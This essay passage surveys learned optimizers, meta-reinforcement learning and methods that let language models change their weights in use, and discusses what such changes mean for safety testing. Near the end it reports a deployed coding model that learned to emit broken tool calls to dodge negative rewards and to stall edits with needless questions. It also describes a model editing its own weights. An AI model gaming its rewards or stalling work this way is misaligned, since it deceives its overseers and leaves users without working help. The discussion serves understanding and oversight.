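Computation may no longer be the main obstacle for learned optimizers, but researchers still have to show that they are worth using. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, write that learned optimizers often can't compete with hand-designed ones, and attribute this to meta-training on short runs. Their method spends more of the computation on longer runs and needs less than seven GPU-hours. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026)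 suggests that short runs can be enough for some designs, since an optimizer meta-trained on runs of only 160 steps generalized to language tasks of 100,000 steps.

### Rules that live in activations

Learned optimizers change another network's weights. A recurrent network can also do its inner learning in its own activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. In 2016, two groups independently tried this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

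Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a recurrent network on a family of related tasks. The trained network's activity then carried out a different reinforcement-learning procedure, suited to that family. Duan and colleagues called their version RL². According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), the network receives the last reward along with the current situation, and its state adapts quickly to the task while the outer algorithm slowly learns what the tasks have in common. On simple tasks, both systems came close to the best known algorithms.

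Suppose such a network must repeatedly choose between two levers, one that pays out 75% of the time and one that pays out 25%, and the better lever changes from task to task. Before the first pull, each lever has a 50% chance of being the better one. If the left lever pays out, the chance that it is the better one rises to 75%, and a second payout from it raises that chance to 90%. The network can choose well with fixed weights if its activations track this one number.

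Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, think that the activations of these networks act as beliefs of this kind. On their account, the network has learned to act well in an environment it can see only partly. "A learned learning algorithm" is still an accurate description, though it sounds less impressive, because updating a belief about the levers is a way of learning which one to pull. The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts of in-context learning overlapped in the same way.

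*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described it as an open question whether a machine could find replacements for basic concepts of reinforcement learning, such as the estimated value of a situation. Five years later, some of the same researchers published DiscoRL in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network supplies the loss function that determines how agents change. The meta-network starts out random, so the first learning rule is random too. Hundreds of agents learn under it in different games, and the outer loop adjusts it so that the agents would have scored better.

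The agents also make predictions with no meaning fixed in advance, and the rule determines how they are used. Some of these predictions turned out to signal upcoming large rewards. A version of the rule developed on 57 Atari games also worked on other kinds of games, and Disco103, a version developed on 103 environments, did better. The rule matched or outperformed leading hand-designed algorithms on several benchmarks.

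According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), an agent's lifetime in the inner loop lasted between 20 and 200 million steps, and the outer loop that found Disco103 ran on 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours. Gaspard, an independent researcher, repeated the procedure at a much smaller scale, using random neural networks as games. The networks determined what happened after each action and how much reward it earned. The resulting rule taught agents better than its untrained starting point did on all 26 test games, but it did worse than DQN, a standard algorithm from the 2010s, on most of them. This was a single run, so it can't show how reliably random games lead to a useful rule.

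Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, point out that after a discovered rule is frozen, the agent's behavior, its stored experience and the rule's internal state all keep changing. They ran Disco103 agents alongside partners that were also learning. In short navigation runs, a team's score rose by 1.07, but the Disco103 agent did 0.12 worse than at the start when they tested it with its original partner. The team's gain came from the partner's learning and from the two agents' adjustments to each other. So a skill may have several origins at the same level, as well as earlier origins that produced those.

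### The loops of a language model

Pre-training and in-context learning fit the same scheme with one change of roles. Let h_t stand for everything a model has computed from the first t tokens of a text, and x_t for the token at position t. Then

h_t = r(h_{t−1}, x_t, W)

L(W) = average over texts of Σ_t error(h_t, x_{t+1})

The activations h take the place of θ, because they change quickly and disappear when the task ends. The weights W take the place of φ, because they determine how the activations change. Pre-training is the outer loop. It counts the error at every token, not just the last, so a model that adapts sooner within a text has a lower total error. Andrychowicz and colleagues likewise trained their optimizer on the sum of the errors after every step, whereas Metz and colleagues counted only the final error.

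The match is loose in one respect. Because the tasks keep changing, a learned optimizer's φ contains little except a method. W contains a method for using the context and also a vast number of facts.

A current language model has at least four nested loops. The speeds come from the models described earlier, except the tuning time, which Metz and colleagues report for Google's large image models.

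| Loop | What changes | One step | The whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Activations | About 13 milliseconds per token (DeepSeek) | Up to 80 minutes for one answer |
| Pre-training | Weights | About 20 seconds per update (Trinity Large) | 33 days |
| Tuning | Step size, its schedule and other settings | One trial run | More than a year |
| Design | Architecture and training rule | One new design | Years; Adam dates from 2014 and is still in common use |

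Only the context and pre-training loops run automatically. The other two usually depend on people, who look at results and decide what to try next. Later training on instructions changes the same weights as pre-training, so it extends the pre-training loop rather than adding another.

### A chain that ends with people

Suppose that engineers had trained a language model with a learned optimizer. Its answer about "blick" would then have this history:

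link between "blick" and 7 = reading(prompt, W)

W = training(text, φ)

φ = meta-training(tasks, ψ)

ψ stands for the settings of the outer rule. Each line explains one thing by means of another, and the next line explains that one. If ψ were also the product of learning, there would be a fourth line. The worry is that an explanation by origin never finishes.

In practice it ends quickly. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) observe in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* that meta-learning usually moves human engineering up a level without removing it. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their optimizer with Adam and chose Adam's step size by random search. In Gaspard's experiment, Adam applied the updates in both loops. The games were random, but Gaspard chose the family they came from and screened them. With Celo2, human choices enter even sooner, because users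 set the step size.

A more general reason is that a rule has to exist before it can train anything, so any chain of learned rules goes back to one that no learned rule trained. This would hold even if optimizers trained their own successors, as programmers use one version of a compiler (a program that translates code for the machine) to build the next. Metz and colleagues tried this with VeLO. It could train an older and simpler kind of learned optimizer, but when they set it to train a new copy of its own design, the run diverged. In 2022, they called self-improving optimizers "currently out of reach".

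People may also be playing a smaller part at the end of the chain. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in which language models help evolve learning rules as programs, though the architecture, optimizer and training loop stay fixed. Models also now write much of the laboratories' own code. An explanation of a training rule might therefore have to go through an earlier model and its training before it reached a person.

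The human choice at the end of a chain can matter less as the chain gets longer. In the one-weight example, a person chose β = 0.01, and that choice mattered a great deal. With β = 0.1, the first outer step would have sent φ to 2.98, and the error on the second task would have risen from 4 to 98. Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, learned such settings by gradient descent, then learned the settings of that process the same way, and so on upward. As they added levels, the results depended much less on the number at the top. A person still sets that number, but it explains less and less of what happens at the bottom.

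### Systems that change themselves

Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to do without an outer optimizer. They built networks that control all of their own numbers, including the weights that determine how they change:

φ_new = g(φ_old, x)

where x is the input, which can include rewards. Such a network could learn, improve its way of learning, and improve its way of improving, with the same numbers doing all three jobs. No separate level would be left for the regress to climb to.

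Being self-modifying doesn't by itself let a network do anything that an in-context learner can't. Kirsch and Schmidhuber show that a network with fixed weights and enough memory can imitate a self-modifying network by storing that network's numbers in its memory. Both networks need starting values, which usually come from an outer loop that people designed.

They get around this by using selection. The program keeps a pool of versions, starting from random numbers. It picks one, favoring those that have earned more reward, runs it for 1,000 steps while it modifies itself, and adds the modified version to the pool. A version's changes pass to its successors, so this system also has the inheritance that the persistence claim describes.

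The experiments were small. In a choice between two levers, one of which always gave a reward, the system found the right lever after about 40 rounds, but making random changes and keeping the best did equally well. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than those changed at random. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that selection had favored better ways of changing as well as better behavior.

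They concede that the architecture is still fixed and that it is an open question whether their selection scheme is itself a minimal outer optimizer. It seems fair to call it one, since people decided that better versions should run more often and how strong that preference should be, and no version can change either decision. The top level remains, but it has shrunk to little more than selection. This may be familiar to biologists, because Mayr's ultimate causes also end in selection, which wasn't learned.

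### Answering each question at its own level

The contrasts in Scholl and Pigliucci's lean version of Mayr's distinction suggest that one can answer a question before answering the next one up, in which case the regress does no damage. Applying these contrasts to learned optimizers is an inference, not something they or the machine-learning researchers wrote.

In the one-weight example, the error on the second task was 0.20 rather than 2.56 because φ was 0.388 rather than 0.1. Running the program with φ set to 0.388 and no outer loop gives the same error. The first task and the value of β explain why φ was 0.388, but the explanation of the error is complete without them. Likewise, for the model that answers 7, φ and ψ are part of the training history that W and the prompt screen off.

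The regress claim can therefore be true at several levels without leaving any particular explanation unfinished. As with ordinary networks, though, the next level up is often the best evidence available. Metz and colleagues describe learned optimizers as often even harder to understand than hand-designed ones. When VeLO trains a network, the error tends to drop sharply just before the end. The immediate reason is that VeLO receives as input how much of the run is left and adjusts its steps accordingly. It is easier to see why VeLO behaves this way from its meta-training, which counted only the final error.

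Under this answer, "proximate" and "ultimate" no longer name fixed processes. VeLO's operation is part of the ultimate cause of the network it trains, but it is also what a proximate explanation of VeLO describes. VeLO's own ultimate cause is those four weeks of meta-training. Mayr never had to specify which mechanism he was explaining, because a warbler has one genetic program and one history of selection. Anyone who applies his terms to a network trained by a learned rule has to specify each time whether they are explaining the network or the rule.

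## When changes made in use persist

Mayr's barrier and the screening-off argument both require that use leave the slow store of information unchanged, but it stays unchanged for different reasons in animals and networks. Mayr thought that information from an animal's body could not get back into the DNA of its germ cells. In a network, this kind of transfer is routine, because training changes the weights in response to text the network has read. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) observe in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* that most AI systems stay static after deployment. This is because developers usually choose to stop training before release.

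The weights a network uses to compute an answer are also the ones that get copied, so it has no equivalent of separate germ cells. An update made on one server can therefore be loaded onto every other server, including those already in use, whereas a grown warbler can't receive a sibling's genes.

The persistence claim has two parts, that what a network acquires in use enters its weights and that copies receive it. Developers have several ways to make a change outlast a forward pass, and these differ on both parts:

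| Method | Where the pairing of "blick" with 7 is stored | How long it lasts | Who else gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context alone | Activations | Until the context ends | Nobody |
| Notes or memory files | Text outside the network | Until someone deletes it | Any model that reads the file |
| Updating weights while reading | Some of the weights | Until the software resets them | Nobody, unless someone saves those weights |
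| Updating at several speeds | Fast-changing weights, then perhaps slower ones | From moments to indefinitely | Copies made after the update |
| Fine-tuning on text the model wrote | Weights | Until later updates overwrite it | Every copy of the new weights |
| Distilling a context | Weights | Until later updates overwrite it | Every copy of the new weights |

### Notes that a model reads back

The simplest way to keep "blick" for the next conversation is for software to save the line "blick goes with 7" and add it to a later context. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes a system that keeps saved text in two stores, one for recent prompts and responses and a longer-lasting one for those that proved frequent or significant. At one setting, the system found a stored match for 47.7% of 310 test prompts.

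Notes don't change the weights, so the persistence claim is false for them. But any copy of the model can read the file and use the pairing, and so can a model from another company, which makes notes more like human culture than like genes. Notes are also easy to correct, since deleting the line removes the pairing.

### Learning while reading

In test-time training, a model goes on training while it reads the user's text. At each token it predicts the next one, the software measures the error ℓ, and the weights take a step:

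W_t = W_{t−1} − η · ∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

This is the ordinary training rule applied to a context. Tandon and colleagues explain it with a network that has no attention, so it can't look back at earlier tokens and has only the current token and its weights.

Suppose such a network gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 after "blick", and has a separate adjustable score for each digit in that position. When it reads "blick 7", training pushes the score of 7 up by 0.9 and each of the other scores down by 0.1. With a step size of 3, the score of 7 ends up 3 points above the others, and its probability becomes

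e³ / (e³ + 9) ≈ 0.69

A second "blick 7" raises it to 0.86. The network can now answer 7 even though it can't look back at the pairing. The prompt became part of the weights' history at the first update, partway through the text.

Weights from ordinary training aren't prepared for such updates. When Tandon and colleagues started from them, the updates helped their attention-free network only slightly. They therefore added an outer loop that chose starting weights W₀ to minimize

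L(W₀) = (1/T) Σ_t ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

Ordinary training would use ℓ_t(W₀), the error without any updates. With starting weights chosen this way, the attention-free network predicted text almost as well as a network with full attention.

Their main model has 3 billion weights. It attends to roughly the last 8,000 tokens and updates its weights after every 1,000. The updates change only MLPs in the last quarter of its layers, and each of these layers also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pre-training. On books of up to 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than one with full attention, and at the longest length it processed the text 2.7 times as fast.

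It did much worse at exact recall. Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in a long text and asked for it:

| Length of text in tokens | Full attention | Updates while reading | Share of the text within the attention window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16,000 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 32,000 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 64,000 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 128,000 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

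The last column, a simple division, nearly matches the model's scores. Apparently the model found the key only when attention could still reach it, and the weight updates did not help. Tandon and colleagues explain that their method compresses what it reads and leaves out details that seem irrelevant.

A single mention of "blick" is such a detail. In the attention-free example, one update was based on the pairing alone, but in the main model the software averages the pairing's correction with those from about 1,000 tokens. Once "blick" is more than 8,000 tokens back, the model would probably have to guess.

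Its weight changes also don't last, because the software resets the weights at the start of each new document, so copies of the model don't inherit them. With resets, the starting weights and the full text of the document still determine the output, apart from the random choice of tokens, much as in ordinary in-context learning. Without resets, working out the output would also require either the current weights or everything the model had read since release. There is some reason to drop the resets, since Tandon and colleagues cite a robot-control experiment in which performance improved much more when the model kept its updates from one moment to the next.

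*Titans* (2025), from Google, instead gives the model a separate memory module that changes its own weights during use. Surprising events change it most. The attention-free example shows why this is natural. The first "blick 7" changed the score of 7 by 0.9, and the second, which was less surprising, changed it by only 0.31. According to *Decision Titan* (2026), Titans also has a forgetting gate, which helps manage what the memory keeps. The results in *Titans* need some caution because *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that they were hard to reproduce, as the original paper came without code and left several design choices open.

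### Several speeds of change

Behrouz and colleagues proposed Hope, a design that fills the gap between fast attention and frozen long-term weights with a chain of MLP blocks that update at different rates. A block with period C stays fixed for C steps, then changes by the sum of the corrections that have built up.

Suppose three blocks of weights are updated every 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The pairing of "blick" with 7 enters the fastest block at once, but enters the slowest only at step 10,000, as one of 10,000 corrections. The prompt therefore becomes part of the weights' history at different times for different blocks. Behrouz and colleagues expect that the model can partly recover knowledge the fast blocks have lost, because slower blocks may still hold it.

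Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, warn that a model can still forget old knowledge when all its blocks update at once, as they would at step 10,000 in this example. They propose an offline "sleep" phase in which the model unlocks unused weights in its slower blocks and trains them to reproduce what the faster ones have learned. The model then practices on text it generates itself.

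Google published a post about this method on 27 October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model learned to translate into a series of new languages with almost no loss on the earlier ones, while a model trained with standard fine-tuning forgot them. The tests used open Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights, and nobody outside the team has replicated the results. The new facts came from documents rather than conversations with users.

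### Fine-tuning on text the model wrote

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let a model write its own training material. Their system, SEAL, handles a new passage in four steps:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of its implications.
2. The software fine-tunes the model on the passage and the list. It does this by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that it adds to the original ones.
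3. The changed model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Its score shows how useful the list was, and an outer loop trains the model to write more lists like the useful ones.

The outer loop was short. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages, and the researchers trained it on the best list for each passage. They then tested it on new passages, either one at a time or with 200 in a single training run. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

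| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own list, without the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and its own list, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Training on the lists helped much more, perhaps because they state the same facts in several ways. For "blick", the model might write "The number for blick is 7" and "The word that goes with 7 is blick". The prompt becomes part of the weights' history at step 2, but through the list the model wrote, so a mistake in the list would enter the weights too.

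Even SEAL's 47% is modest. Zweiger and colleagues chose these passages because the model could fully understand them in context, so the weights retained only part of what the model could use while reading.

Later updates also damage earlier ones. Suppose a network computes its number for "blick" as u + v and for "dax" as u + w, and all three weights start at 0. Training on "blick" until the answer is 7 sets u and v to 3.5. The answer for "dax" is now 3.5 and should be 3, so training on "dax" alone lowers u and w by 0.25 each. This corrects "dax" but lowers the answer for "blick" to 6.75, because the two words share u.

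Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL for forgetting by giving it one passage after another and retesting it on the earlier ones. Its accuracy on those declined gradually but did not collapse. *STABLE* (2025) attributes the problem to SEAL's lack of any check on forgetting, and adds a step that evaluates each proposed update before accepting it, rejecting it or scaling it down. Such checks take time. In SEAL, a single round of writing, updating and testing took 30 to 45 seconds.

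### Moving a context into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a context as it would with one. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a "teacher" model sees the context c and a "student" sees only the question x. The student writes an answer, and training reduces the difference between the two models' predictions for each token:

D = Σ_y p_student(y | x) · ln [p_student(y | x) / p_teacher(y | c, x)]

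Suppose the teacher has read the prompt and gives 7 a probability of 0.98, dividing the rest evenly among the other nine digits. A student that gives every digit 0.1 has D ≈ 3.2. As training brings D down to 0, the student learns to answer 7 without the prompt. This resembles genetic assimilation, but Waddington's flies already had the gene variants, while the pairing of "blick" with 7 came from the context.

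Some methods write the change into the weights more directly. Dherin and colleagues' formula gave the weight change that would have the same effect as a context, and *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) fits a fixed weight change of this kind for instructions such as rewriting a sentence without toxic language. In *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), the frozen model reads a passage once, and a second network turns its activations into an adapter. With the adapter, the model can answer questions without the passage. Producing the adapter takes no gradient steps, so a forward pass supplies the new weights.

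Such an adapter is between a note and an ordinary update. It consists of weights that every copy of the model can load, but it leaves the original file unchanged, and removing the adapter removes the passage. Developers can also combine a change in the weights with examples in the context. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), an update designed for prompts that also contain examples did better than the examples alone, though it required larger changes.

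Weights seem to store exact figures poorly. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 on Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech that trains models on articles and questions about invented events of the 2030s. Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 53.73% after a competing method. But the updated models were sometimes worse at reproducing exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and a database lookup worked better. The 7 that goes with "blick" is also exact and arbitrary, so a note may preserve it better than a weight update.

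### What has reached users by late 2026

Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, is the clearest published example of a deployed model that changes through use. Cursor uses people's interactions with the model as a training signal and produces a new checkpoint every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates its description of the process to March 2026. According to a summary by daily.dev, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

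Composer's weights don't change during a session, but changes made in use persist in the system as a whole, because some users' sessions change the model that later users receive. This is close to the inheritance Mayr found unthinkable. It is also fast, since the next "generation" arrives the same day, and it isn't limited to descendants of the copies that had the experience.

It is less clear what this training would store about "blick". If a user pairs it with 7 and keeps the resulting code, training rewards an answer that the model gave while the pairing was in its context. That would mainly strengthen the model's tendency to use such pairings, and might teach it little about the link between "blick" and 7. A session can therefore change the weights without storing in them what the user told the model.

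Methods that change a model's weights as it reads seem to be mostly at the research stage. Google's post on sleep does not mention deployment, according to Search Engine Journal, and describes a method that works within a fixed architecture under training rules that people define.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a more radical experiment, which appeared in November 2026. In it, researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, some graded math answers and a programming workspace with training tools switched off. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves, and no one had independently replicated the experiment by late November.

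Every session in that experiment started from the original weights, so the model didn't build on its earlier edits and the gains didn't accumulate. The edits could still be inherited, since anyone can copy an edited file. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way. The Rio Times also reports that GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised the small model's score on a set of 500 math problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

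### What earlier tests still cover

Let W be the weights that safety testers examined, c a text the model reads later, and W′ the result:

W′ = update(W, c)

answer = f(W′, question)

The update moves c from the context into the history that produced W′, and anyone who knows W′ can predict the answer without c. But the testers sampled f_W, and users now get f_W′. If 3,000 tests without a failure showed that W failed on fewer than about one context in a thousand, they give no such limit for W′. Even a failure that testers had found in W might not recur in W′.

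A small change to the weights can cause a large change in behavior, as the edit of 0.016% shows. Updates can also introduce faults that no earlier test could have found. According to daily.dev, training on use taught Composer to produce broken tool calls, which let it avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

The testers' problem depends on whether a change reaches every user or only one. If a company updates one model for everybody, testers can examine each version, though a new checkpoint every five hours would mean about 34 a week. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* reports that Cursor evaluates each checkpoint before releasing it, but a model would be replaced many times before a week-long evaluation of it finished. If each user's copy updates separately, there may be as many versions as users. Tandon and colleagues draw a similar contrast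 between a chatbot that is retrained every hour but is the same for everyone and a person's brain, which learns from that person's own life.

Testing is easier when a model keeps notes and its weights reset, because it returns to the weights that were tested. Testers can treat a memory file or a long document as another context and try the model with different ones. If changes stay in the weights, they would also have to test the updating process, by letting copies of W read many different texts, including hostile ones, and examining the resulting models. They should also save W, so that engineers can compare it with the updated weights and restore it if an update goes wrong. Restoring W would also undo any useful changes made since it was saved, and recovering those would require a record of the texts that caused them.
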